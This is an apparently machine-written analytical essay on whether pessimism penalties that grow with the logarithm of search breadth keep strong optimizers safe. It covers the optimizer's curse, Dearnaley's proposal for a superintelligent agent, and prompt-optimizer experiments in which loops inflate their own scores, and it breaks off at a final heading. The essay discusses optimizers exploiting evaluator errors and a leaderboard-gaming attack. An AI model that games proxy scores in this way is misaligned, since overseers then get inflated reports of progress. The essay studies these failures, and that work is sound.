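# Whether logarithmic pessimism scaling makes stronger search safe

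## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Logarithmic pessimism scaling is a rule for choosing among many options when the chooser can only estimate how good each one is. This problem arises when a program plays a board game, a company tests ten versions of a web page, or a language model drafts a hundred answers and keeps one. Each option has a true value, and the system ranks options by a proxy score, which is its estimate of that value. The estimation error is the proxy score minus the true value, so it is positive when the system overrates an option. Picking the top score favors options with large positive errors. A common defense is to subtract a pessimism penalty, usually a multiple of the score's error bar, from each score before comparing the options.

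The search breadth, N, is the number of options the system compares before choosing one. The penalty needs to grow only with the logarithm of N, or with the square root of that logarithm when the errors behave like draws from a normal distribution. By this calculation, a search a hundred thousand times wider needs a penalty less than twice as large, which suggests that much stronger search needs only slightly more caution. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a given system only under conditions that are often hard to meet.

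### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is the tendency of the best-scoring option to be overrated, even when each score is unbiased before selection. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst scores each option with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one, then picks the option with the highest score. The highest of three such scores averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. The expected overestimate is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, it is around two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

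The effect has the same direction even if the errors are not normal or independent. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero because nobody selected that option for its score, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when the options have equal true values, because then only noise separates their scores. When the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected overestimate falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. When they are −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. The correction does not change the figure of 0.85 for equal options.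 *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of inflation for loops that select proposed improvements to a language model by their measured gains.

### From one error to a million

How large a penalty must be depends on how rare large errors are. Roughly, an error is sub-Gaussian with width s if its large values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The exact definition is that the error e has mean zero and that the average of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²s²/2) for every number λ. Any error that has mean zero and stays within an interval of length L is sub-Gaussian with width L/2, whatever the shape of its distribution.

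The derivation has three steps, all of them in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Start with a single error and a threshold t. Markov's inequality puts the chance that e exceeds t at no more than the average of exp(λe) divided by exp(λt), which the definition caps at exp(λ²s²/2 − λt). Choosing λ = t/s² makes this cap as small as possible:

chance that one error exceeds t ≤ exp(−t²/2s²)

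Next comes the union bound, which says that the chance that any of N bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances:

chance that some error among N exceeds t ≤ N · exp(−t²/2s²)

Finally, pick a failure probability d that seems tolerable, set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − d, no error among the N exceeds

s · √(2 ln(N/d))

That is the logarithmic rule for sub-Gaussian errors. (Errors with somewhat fatter tails can need a penalty that grows with log N itself, and some errors need far more.) Under the same assumptions, the winner's average error is at most s · √(2 ln N). The table gives both quantities in units of s, with d at 1%.

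| Options compared (N) | Cap on the winner's average error | Penalty that covers every error with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 trillion | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Most of the penalty is already there at N = 1, where it provides the 99% confidence. Going from ten options to a million adds 2.4 widths to it. The formula also doesn't exaggerate by much for independent normal errors, the case it fits best. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of such errors does scale as √(2 ln N).

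This derivation does not assume that the errors are independent. The union bound adds probabilities rather than multiplying them, so it holds however the events are related. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) gives a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that version also uses only the union bound and the tail bound. Dependence does change the size of the curse. Suppose two options have equal true value, and the scores overrate or underrate each by one point with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's error averages half a point. If the errors are always identical, the average is zero. If they are always opposite, one score is always too high, and the winner's error is always a full point. The penalty covers all three cases. Positive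 correlation lowers the effective breadth, which is the number of independent options that would produce the same selection bias, so the formula is then more cautious than it needs to be.

Saying that the noise is not independent is therefore not a refutation by itself. People who say it may mean that repeated measurements of one option share a mistake, so averaging them shrinks the true error less than the calculated error bar suggests. Or they may mean that the search generates new options in response to earlier errors. These are good objections, but they concern the width s and the count N.

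### A penalty that changes the choice

Suppose a designer consults the table for a system that compares a million options of equal width, and subtracts 6.1s from every score. The system still makes the same choice, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order. The designer gets a less optimistic forecast of what the chosen option will deliver, which is useful, but the forecast affects behavior only if someone acts on it, for instance by rejecting the option when its reduced score is too low.

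The penalty can change which option wins only if it differs between options. If option i has its own width sᵢ, the penalty subtracted from its score is sᵢ · √(2 ln(N/d)). The derivation still holds because each option's error has at most a d/N chance of exceeding its penalty.

In a two-option example, option A scores 5 with a width of 0.5, and option B scores 7 with a width of 2. With N = 2 and d = 1%, the multiplier √(2 ln 200) is about 3.26. A's penalized score is 5 − 1.63 = 3.37, and B's is 7 − 6.51 = 0.49, so the system picks A. If the system had subtracted 6.51 from both scores, it would have picked B, by 0.49 to −1.51. A overtakes B once the multiplier exceeds 1.33, which is the difference in scores divided by the difference in widths. A larger N increases A's lead. If the same two options were in a list of a million, the multiplier would be 6.07 and the penalized scores would be 1.97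 and −5.14.

Statisticians call such a penalized score a lower confidence bound, and some writers on AI alignment have proposed that capable agents rank their plans by one. The best-studied use is in offline learning, where a system must choose from a fixed record of past trials and cannot run new ones. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the principle that options with fewer samples should be treated more conservatively, because their averages are more volatile. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows what goes wrong otherwise. One steady option always pays 1/2. The others pay 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, and the record contains very few trials of them. If one of these was tried only once and happened to pay 1, its proxy score is 1 and it beats the steady option, which is better on average. The remedy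 is to subtract √(ln(2K/d)/2n) from each option's score, where K is the number of options and n is the number of times that option was tried. With two options, d = 1% and a thousand trials of the steady option, the lucky option loses 1.73 and the steady one loses 0.05, so the steady option wins.

The curse also does more harm when some scores are much noisier than others. If every option has the same normal error and the system knows nothing else about them, the top-scoring option is still the best choice, though its true value tends to be lower than its score. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a trader who decides when to sell a stock using forecasts that are unbiased but noisier for later dates. The trader samples some dates and sells at the one with the highest forecast. As the trader samples more dates, the average true profit falls, eventually below the profit from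 picking a date at random, because the extra search finds more flukes among the noisy dates.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction instead of a penalty. It combines each score with a prior estimate of the option's value, which moves noisy scores a long way toward the prior and precise ones hardly at all. This requires a prior distribution over true values, and Ben-Haim asks where one would get it. The penalty requires only error bars, which is an advantage if they are reliable.

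### Three conditions

The arithmetic supports a guarantee only if the system has a valid, known error bar for each option. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) calls such a set of error bars an uncertainty quantifier, and requires that with high probability they contain the errors for every situation and action at once. Error bars that are right on average are not enough, because the search does not pick an average option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomized treatments, and evaluates the chosen treatment on a separate part of the sample. Despite these standard precautions, the optimizer chooses a treatment where the data are sparse, and the model predicts a benefit although the realized outcome is zero.

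The derivation also assumes that the list of options was fixed without regard to the errors. If the system writes new options after seeing some scores, N has to count every option it might have proposed, including those it never did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) counts this way, and its bound contains the logarithm of the number of policies in the whole class from which the algorithm could return one. A search that makes twenty yes-or-no decisions, each based on the last score, examines perhaps twenty or forty options, but it could have ended at any of about a million.

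A million options is still harmless, as the table shows, but the penalty can become too large to leave any option with a useful guarantee if the logarithm of the count is large enough. Suppose d = 1%, scores run from 0 to 1, and each score has a width of 0.1. The penalty for a million options is 0.61, so a good option can still have a positive guaranteed value. But there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible hundred-word texts from a vocabulary of ten thousand, and the penalty for that many options is about 43 widths, or 4.3, which is more than four times the length of the whole scale. The inequality remains true, but it is a vacuous bound, meaning a guarantee too loose to be informative. Better measurement helps, since a hundred times as many independent trials make each error bar ten times narrower. Having few serious contenders also helps. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian,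 2024) constructs a correction that shrinks when most candidates trail far behind the leader, and that approaches the ordinary error bar for a single option as the leader pulls away.

### What "safe" might mean

If all of this holds, the chosen option's score is, at a minimum, no longer inflated. With probability at least 1 − d, no option's true value is below its penalized score, and that includes the winner, however the system picked it. A uniform penalty is enough for this if it covers the widest error bar. The system may still choose a poor option.

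A designer may also want the choice to be no worse than some reference, such as the version of a product already in use or what a model would have produced without any selection. The penalty comes close to guaranteeing this. If the reference is on the list, the winner's penalized score is at least as high as the reference's. If the system also does not underrate the reference by more than the reference's own penalty, the winner's true value falls short of the reference's by at most twice that penalty. This limit depends on how well the system has measured the reference, not on the winner's error bar, which is why *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* can guarantee performance close to that of any policy that the data cover well. A designer who will accept no shortfall needs a stricter rule that keeps the reference unless a challenger's lower confidence bound exceeds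 the reference's upper one.

An accurate forecast of an option's value does not guarantee that the option is the best choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several treatments and deploy the winner, and they measure three gaps. Suppose the winner scores 10, its true value is 6, and the best available treatment is worth 8. The score overstates the winner's value by 4 and the best achievable value by 2, and the company loses 2 by choosing the wrong treatment. The first gap always equals the sum of the other two. In their simulations, no correction is best on every measure, and they recommend the uncorrected scores for limiting the loss from choosing wrongly. Those simulations do not settle what to do when error bars differ widely, but even then pessimism has no general advantage in finding the best option. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline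 and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choice are equally good in the worst case for simple offline problems. Optimism may do better when the good options are the rarely tried ones.

The strongest meaning of "safe" is that the system chooses no catastrophic option. If the winner's penalized score is above the level that counts as catastrophe, the bound also guarantees this, except with probability d. A 1% chance of disaster at each choice is intolerable, but d is inside the same logarithm as N, so reducing it raises the penalty only slightly. For a million options, cutting d from 1% to one in a billion raises the penalty from 6.1 widths to 8.3. This relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption holding more than eight widths from the center, where a normal error falls less than once in a quadrillion draws, so no test can collect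 enough errors to check it.

Critics raise three objections to the logarithmic rule. First, guarantees for deep neural networks are typically vacuous, so there may be no usable error bar to multiply. Second, it is unclear what N should be for a generative policy, which writes its own options instead of selecting from a list, because the policy's breadth is hard to define. Third, capable optimizers find systematic errors, which an evaluator makes on every option of a certain kind, and an error bar for random noise does not cover them.

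## An agent that ranks plans by a lower confidence bound

The fullest argument that pessimism can keep a strong search safe comes from Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, in two posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The later post dates from January 2024. The posts concern a hypothetical agent, at least as capable as people, that reasons in an approximately Bayesian way. It assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works and what humans value, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Each hypothesis predicts a value for each plan. An agent that picks the plan with the highest average prediction suffers from the optimizer's curse. Dearnaley thinks a highly intelligent agent would very probably know this and correct for it.

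The agent estimates each plan's value and the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. It then subtracts standard deviations from the estimate, using more when it compares more plans (two for about 40 plans, five for about 200,000). Next it draws error bars of that length around every score and counts the plans whose bars overlap the leader's. A smaller count means fewer standard deviations and shorter bars, so more plans drop out and the agent counts again. Dearnaley expects the count to settle quickly, so that its starting value hardly matters.

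The error bars reflect Knightian uncertainty, which here means doubt about which hypothesis is right, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. In one example, the agent is almost certain that plan A is worth 1. It gives 99% probability to a hypothesis on which plan B is worth about ten million, and 1% to another on which B is worth minus a billion. Dearnaley puts B's average value at about 2, which would beat A, but the payoff in the post, 10,000,002, gives an average of about −100,000. The example works with a payoff of 10,101,012, and raising the probability of disaster by two parts in a billion would then make the average negative. Any lower confidence bound stricter than 99% puts B at minus a billion, so the agent picks A. It can then look for an easy way to find out which hypothesis is true, as someone who had never seen lava might throw in a twig and watch from a distance.

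### Checking the number of standard deviations

Among 40 normally distributed errors, about two lie more than two standard deviations from zero, one of them on the high side. Dearnaley expects the same of 200,000 errors at five standard deviations, but on average only about 0.1 would lie that far out. About two would lie beyond 4.4 standard deviations. The post also describes the five-deviation penalty as a 99.999% bound, which does match two errors in 200,000, so the mistake is probably in converting that percentage to standard deviations.

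The mistake makes the agent more cautious. For 200,000 plans, the cap on the winner's average error, √(2 ln N), is 4.9 standard deviations, so five is reasonable as an upper bound, and the chance that any error exceeds five is about 6%. But for 40 plans the cap is 2.7, and if the agent subtracts only two standard deviations, it has a 60% chance of overrating at least one plan by more than the penalty. A designer who wanted the 99% guarantee derived earlier would subtract 4.1 standard deviations for 40 plans and 5.8 for 200,000.

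The recount needs more care, because the plans that survive it are not a fresh sample. Suppose one plan is worth 10, 200,000 are worth −3, and every score has a standard deviation of 1. With error bars of five standard deviations, the leader survives along with about 270 bad plans, all of which have errors above 3. A penalty of about three standard deviations would suit 270 fresh errors, but the largest error among these survivors is still around 4.5, because the agent discarded only the plans with lower scores. The best plan still wins in this case, but the reduced penalty no longer guarantees that every remaining plan is worth at least its lower bound. Zrnic and Fithian's correction, which also shrinks when most candidates score far below the leader, achieves a similar reduction and comes with a proof.

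Dearnaley concedes that the errors may not be normal. They can have fatter tails if a few pieces of evidence carry most of the weight, or if the agent started from a seriously flawed prior. This could change the penalty a great deal. Suppose the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed error. Among 40 plans, one error is likely to exceed 1.8 standard deviations on the high side, slightly less than for normal errors. Among 200,000 plans, that threshold rises to about 35 standard deviations, compared with 4.4 for normal errors. An agent that had tested its error bars only on small searches would have no warning of the difference.

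According to the posts, errors may also be correlated, because one mistaken belief can affect many plans at once. Dearnaley treats this as a reason to lower the count of plans and admits that the right reduction is hard to estimate, though skipping it is safe if the error bars are right.

### Counting hypotheses instead of plans

Dearnaley argues that the number of independent errors would stay limited even if an agent generated endless plans. If the errors come from wrong probabilities on a fixed set of hypotheses, there can be no more independent errors than hypotheses. If hypotheses about the world interact with hypotheses about human values, the limit can be as high as the product of the two numbers. The limit then rises only when the agent thinks of a new hypothesis, however many plans it examines.

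There is a limit of this kind, but it is much higher than the argument suggests. The error in a plan's score is the sum of the errors in the hypotheses' probabilities, each multiplied by the plan's value if that hypothesis is true. Plans weight these errors differently, so a wide search can find a plan that does well under exactly the hypotheses whose probabilities the agent overestimates. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses whose probabilities have roughly independent normal errors of equal size, and each plan gains or loses one unit under each hypothesis. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans. The most overrated plan gains wherever the probability is too high and loses wherever it is too low. Its error averages about 8 times the standard deviation of a single plan's error, compared with 2.5 times for the largest of 100 independent errors.

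In this example, the worst error grows with the square root of the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, it is about 800 standard deviations, while the logarithmic rule for a million options gives 5.3. The limit also depends on one of the hypotheses being right. If they all leave out the same fact, correcting their probabilities would not remove the error.

### The look-elsewhere effect in physics

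When a reader suggested testing the correction on language models, Dearnaley questioned the need, because experimental particle physicists use it as standard procedure. They call the problem the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle can show up as a bump in a graph of event counts by mass. If physicists don't know the particle's mass in advance, they slide a bump of the expected shape along the range and record how well it fits at each point. Even if no particle exists, a fit as good as the best one is more likely to appear somewhere in the range than at one fixed mass. The trial factor is the first probability divided by the second.

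The range contains infinitely many masses, but neighboring ones share most of their events, so their fits rise and fall together. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, use this to get a finite number of trials. They simulate data that contain no particle and compute a fit statistic q at each mass, where q is the square of the significance in standard deviations. Then they count how often q rises through a low level, 0.5. In their example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings. An earlier theorem by the statistician R. B. Davies supplies the rate at which crossings become rarer at higher levels. At five standard deviations, where q is 25, the expected number is

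4.34 · exp(−(25 − 0.5)/2) ≈ 0.00002

A fluctuation that large at one fixed mass has a chance of about 0.0000006, so the trial factor is about 37. Gross and Vitells interpret the scan as about 5.6 independent regions. The trial factor is larger than 5.6 because the fit also adjusts the mass within each region. They compared the formula with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for large fluctuations. Directly measuring the chance of a five-standard-deviation fluctuation would take around ten million simulations. *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search* (2011) extends the method to two dimensions, such as positions on the sky, where only 20 simulations are needed to calibrate it.

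The effective breadth of such a scan depends mainly on the length of the range divided by the width of the bump. For the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported a significance of 5.9 standard deviations at the best mass and 5.1 after correcting for its search range (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*). The trial factor was about 100, but correcting for it reduced the significance by less than one standard deviation, as expected under the logarithmic rule.

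Physicists can trust the correction because they can test the search on simulated data where they know the answer. If a simulation contains no particle, every bump in it is an error, so running the full analysis on many such simulations shows how large the biggest error tends to be. Grosso and colleagues note that the calibration is only as good as the model of the background, which physicists usually constrain with real data. Physicists can also check a surprising bump against new data. An agent would need simulated worlds in which it knew the true value of every plan, including kinds of plan that nobody has tried. It could build good simulations for familiar plans, but the error bars on those plans are already fairly reliable.

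Even physicists cannot count all of their searches. Grosso and colleagues trace the field's five-standard-deviation requirement to a 1968 survey by Rosenfeld, who estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce a five-standard-deviation bump about once every 35 years. The threshold is still useful because nobody formally corrects for all the searches in a laboratory.

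The shortcut also fails for searches that use flexible machine-learning models, because these can fit fluctuations of any shape anywhere in the data. Grosso and colleagues say that calibrating such a search at five standard deviations would take about ten million simulations, with the model retrained on each, which is computationally impractical for most current models. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies the Gross–Vitells formula to anomaly detection, but reports the result only as an upper bound and warns that the formula's assumptions are weakest in the extreme tail. An agent that invents its own plans is more like these flexible searches than like a search for a bump along one axis. The physics precedent therefore supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that such an agent could obtain the error bars.

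### Twenty childminders and eight cubic metres

Dearnaley defended the rule in the comments on another LessWrong post, which argued that an aligned superintelligence must be possible in principle. In Dearnaley's sketch, the superintelligence would predict how desirable people would find each possible state of the world, subtract enough from each prediction to overcome the look-elsewhere effect, and search all realizable states for the best. A critic objected to launching a powerful search and then fixing it with some handwaving. Picking the best of 20 local childminders by quality and cost is probably fine, the critic wrote, but searching all possible states of matter in an 8-cubic-metre volume is "really dangerous". The critic was probably Roko, the post's pseudonymous author, whose replies to another reader appear in *All of drocta's Comments + Replies*.

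Dearnaley replied that the rule already covers this case, because the penalty increases with the number of bits of search. Choosing among 20 childminders takes just over four bits. The number of bits needed to choose among all the arrangements of matter is a large multiple of Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10²³), so the agent would have to stay much closer to what it knows.

The reply gives no figure for the penalty. A search of B bits compares N = 2ᴮ options, so the penalty of √(2 ln N) standard deviations is about 1.18 · √B. The logarithm doesn't reduce this further, because the number of bits is already the logarithm of the number of options. For the childminders, the penalty is 2.4 standard deviations. If the volume of matter takes 10²⁸ bits, roughly the entropy of 8 cubic metres of air (denser matter would need more), the penalty is about 10¹⁴ standard deviations.

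If plans are scored from 0 to 1, a plan whose score has a standard deviation of 0.1 would lose about twelve trillion points. To reduce the loss to half a point, the agent would need around 6 × 10²⁶ independent trials of that plan. The rule therefore protects people by ruling out almost every unfamiliar plan. Dearnaley accepts that the agent would consider only a limited range of plans, and compares this range to the Overton window, the range of policies that a society takes seriously. The agent could widen its range with easy, safe experiments, such as the twig in the lava, but not by searching harder on the same evidence.

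This answers part of the criticism, since the correction has a formula and an agent with accurate error bars would hire a local childminder instead of assembling one from atoms. However, it gives up the idea that a much stronger search needs only slightly more caution, and it relies on the error bars far more heavily than the childminder case does. With a multiplier of 10¹⁴, a difference of 10⁻¹⁴ between two plans' error bars counts as much as a full point of difference in their scores, so the agent in effect picks the plan it believes it understands best. Among so many arrangements of matter, some may well look familiar to the agent when they are not. Their scores would barely be reduced, so the search would favor them.

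Under Dearnaley's limit on independent errors, an agent with a million hypotheses would subtract about five standard deviations, compared with about 800 if the errors combined as in the example with gains and losses. With the smaller penalty, the agent might accept many more unfamiliar plans. But safety would depend on whether its hypotheses included the ways a new arrangement of matter could go wrong, and the critic was worried about arrangements that nobody has thought of.

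## Prompt optimizers that keep whatever scores better

A prompt optimizer improves the instruction that a language model follows on a task. It generates new versions of the instruction, scores them on a set of test questions, and keeps a version that scores better than the current one. This process fits the assumptions of the logarithmic rule much better than Dearnaley's hypothetical agent does. The number of candidates is known, and each score is an average over test questions, so its error bar is easy to calculate. Anyone can also estimate an instruction's true value by trying it on several hundred new questions.

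Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft made that comparison in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, mostly with small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new instructions. The loop scores all four on a test set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The test set stays the same for all 20 rounds. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, 600 questions held out from the loop give a much better estimate of an instruction's true value.

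### How much of a measured gain is luck

In Hu and Tang's model, the measured gain of a rewrite is its true gain plus two errors. All four rewrites share one error because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction happens to do badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. The shared error doesn't affect which rewrite scores highest, and it averages zero on fresh questions. The other error is specific to each rewrite and causes the optimizer's curse.

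Suppose the rewrites' true gains are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and their specific errors with standard deviation e. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), apart from the shared error. The best of K rewrites leads the average rewrite by κ times that amount, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. (The cap √(2 ln K) gives 1.67 for four draws, about 60% too high.) A fraction e²/(s² + e²) of the lead is luck, so the expected overstatement is

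κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

For example, let s be 8 percentage points and e be 6 points with 16 test questions. The best of four rewrites scores 10.3 points above the average, of which 3.7 are luck. With 16 rewrites, the luck rises to 6.4 points, less than double. Testing four rewrites on 256 questions reduces e to 1.5 points and the luck to 0.3.

The formula covers the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop adopts it. Luck tends to inflate the scores of adopted rewrites more, especially when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the error in its score. If it still scores as an improvement, that error averages 1.53 standard deviations. Harmful rewrites were common in the experiments. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current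 instruction, depending on the model and task.

### The first round and the later ones

Predicting how much the gains from adopted rewrites are overstated requires an estimate of their typical true gains. Hu and Tang took this estimate from separate pilot runs and fixed it before the main runs. The table compares the predictions with the average overstatement, in percentage points. Its last two columns cover adoptions that replaced an instruction the loop had already selected on the same questions.

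| Test questions | First round, observed | First round, predicted | Later adoptions, observed | Later adoptions, same formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The first-round averages agree well with the formula, but they are based on 72 adoptions, and the errors in individual settings are larger. With 16 questions, the smallest model's overstatement was 1.9 points on TREC, where the formula gave 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, where it gave 7.0.

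In later rounds, the formula predicts about twice the observed overstatement. The current instruction was adopted partly because it got lucky on these particular questions, so a new rewrite without the same luck has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it would act like an uncalculated pessimism penalty. The overstatements still add up from one adoption to the next. By rounds 11 to 20, the current instruction's score was inflated relative to the starting instruction's by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

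These figures come from a study by Hu and Tang, who wrote down their hypotheses and design in advance. The study had eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. Its clearest result is the gap between the loop's final score and its held-out accuracy, which was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The loop did little damage there, but the improvement it recorded was not real. On TREC, the noise also reduced real improvement, since the smallest model gained 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256.

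### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried several stricter acceptance rules, which seem the obvious remedy. A significance test adopts a rewrite only if it beats the current instruction by a convincing margin, which in effect penalizes every rewrite. A Bayesian rule estimates each rewrite's true gain from the pilot runs and adopts the best one only if its estimate is positive. "Select-then-confirm" picks the winner on half the questions and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.

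In single decisions on 16 fresh questions, the Bayesian rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of cases instead of 44%. This advantage disappeared over whole runs with a reused test set. There, the Bayesian rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically clear. On TREC, the significance test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one, because with 16 questions it hardly ever adopted a rewrite.

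One likely reason is that rewrites of the same instruction have similar error bars, so a penalty rarely changes which one ranks first but can change whether the loop adopts it. If lock-in already blocks unconvincing rewrites, an additional penalty may mainly block good ones.

If the goal is to report progress accurately, another solution takes less compute. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to score candidates.

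### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. They measured the scores the optimizers use for selection, not the gains their developers reported. GEPA keeps a growing pool of instructions, has a language model revise them after examining failures, and returns the instruction with the best score on a reused set of questions. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of candidate instructions, then searches that list.

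With 16 selection questions, GEPA's score on TREC rose by 45.0 points after 2,250 scored answers, while held-out accuracy rose by 18.5. With 256 questions and the same budget, the score rose by 17.0 points and held-out accuracy by 19.0. The smaller set let GEPA build a pool of 91 candidates instead of nine, but the wider search didn't raise held-out accuracy any further. When GEPA started from its own best earlier instructions and used 16 questions, its score rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

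This is roughly the pattern the logarithmic rule predicts. Going from nine candidates to 91 raises the expected maximum of the normal draws only from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, while cutting the questions from 256 to 16 makes each error four times as wide. But the formula underestimates GEPA's large overstatements, which were 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. In the TREC run with 16 questions, the formula predicted 14.1 points and the actual overstatement was 26.5. This is probably because GEPA also uses these questions to decide which instructions enter its pool, so the pool is not a fresh set of candidates. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list, and with 16 questions its overstatement was 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77, below the predicted 9.0 and 7.7.

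### Counting the proposals that nobody made

N has to include proposals that the search never made, as with the twenty yes-or-no decisions earlier. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of this problem. If an analyst fixes k questions before seeing a dataset of n records, the largest error in the answers grows like √(log k / n). If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are exact averages over the data, the worst-case error grows like √(k/n).

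An example in their appendix shows how this happens. An analyst has 10,000 records with 1,000 attributes each, all independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst looks for a weighted combination of attributes with a high average, using weights whose squares sum to 1. Every combination has a true average of zero, and its measured average has a standard error of 0.01. If the analyst fixed 1,001 combinations in advance, the largest error would average at most 0.037.

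Now let the analyst measure each attribute separately and then build one combination, with equal weights that are positive where the attribute's average was positive and negative where it was negative. This also takes 1,001 measurements. The last one averages

√(2 · 1,000 / (π · 10,000)) ≈ 0.25

That is 25 standard errors of pure noise. The union bound still holds if N counts all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of signs the analyst could have ended with, which makes the cap √(2 ln N) 37 standard errors. But ln N is then proportional to the number of measurements, so the error can grow with the square root of that number, as it did in the earlier example with 100 hypotheses.

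The same count gives a guarantee for Hu and Tang's loops. Each round has five possible outcomes, because the loop adopts one of four rewrites or none. In the preregistered runs, the examples of the model's mistakes came from a separate set of questions, so these outcomes were the only information about the test set that could influence later rewrites. Twenty rounds allow 5²⁰ histories, or about 95 trillion. A penalty of 8.6 widths covers all of them with 99% probability, compared with 4.2 widths for 80 instructions fixed in advance. Logarithmic scaling works well here, since adaptive reuse only roughly doubles the penalty.

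The widths make the penalty too large to be useful. An average over n right-or-wrong answers has a width of up to 1/(2√n), which is 12.5 points for 16 questions and 3.1 points for 256. The penalty is then 107 points with 16 questions, which is vacuous because accuracy only runs from 0 to 100. With 256 questions it is 27 points, although the actual gaps were 1 to 5 points. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but a designer who relied on it would reject nearly every useful rewrite.

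An evaluator can also make the worst case less severe by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues show that if the evaluator adds random noise to each answer, the dataset needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of adaptive questions, rather than in proportion to the number itself. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) tightens these bounds.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler method for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. The public leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of 0.1, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about ten times. For 1,000 submissions, this leaves at most about 2¹⁸³ possible leaderboard histories, however the team reacts to its scores. With a suitable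 step, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, ignoring a small additional term. No method can do better than √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard that gave precise scores showed a strong improvement, although the final submission was no better than coin-flipping on other data. The Ladder's error stayed about as small as if the submissions had been fixed in advance.

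### Test sets that survived years of reuse

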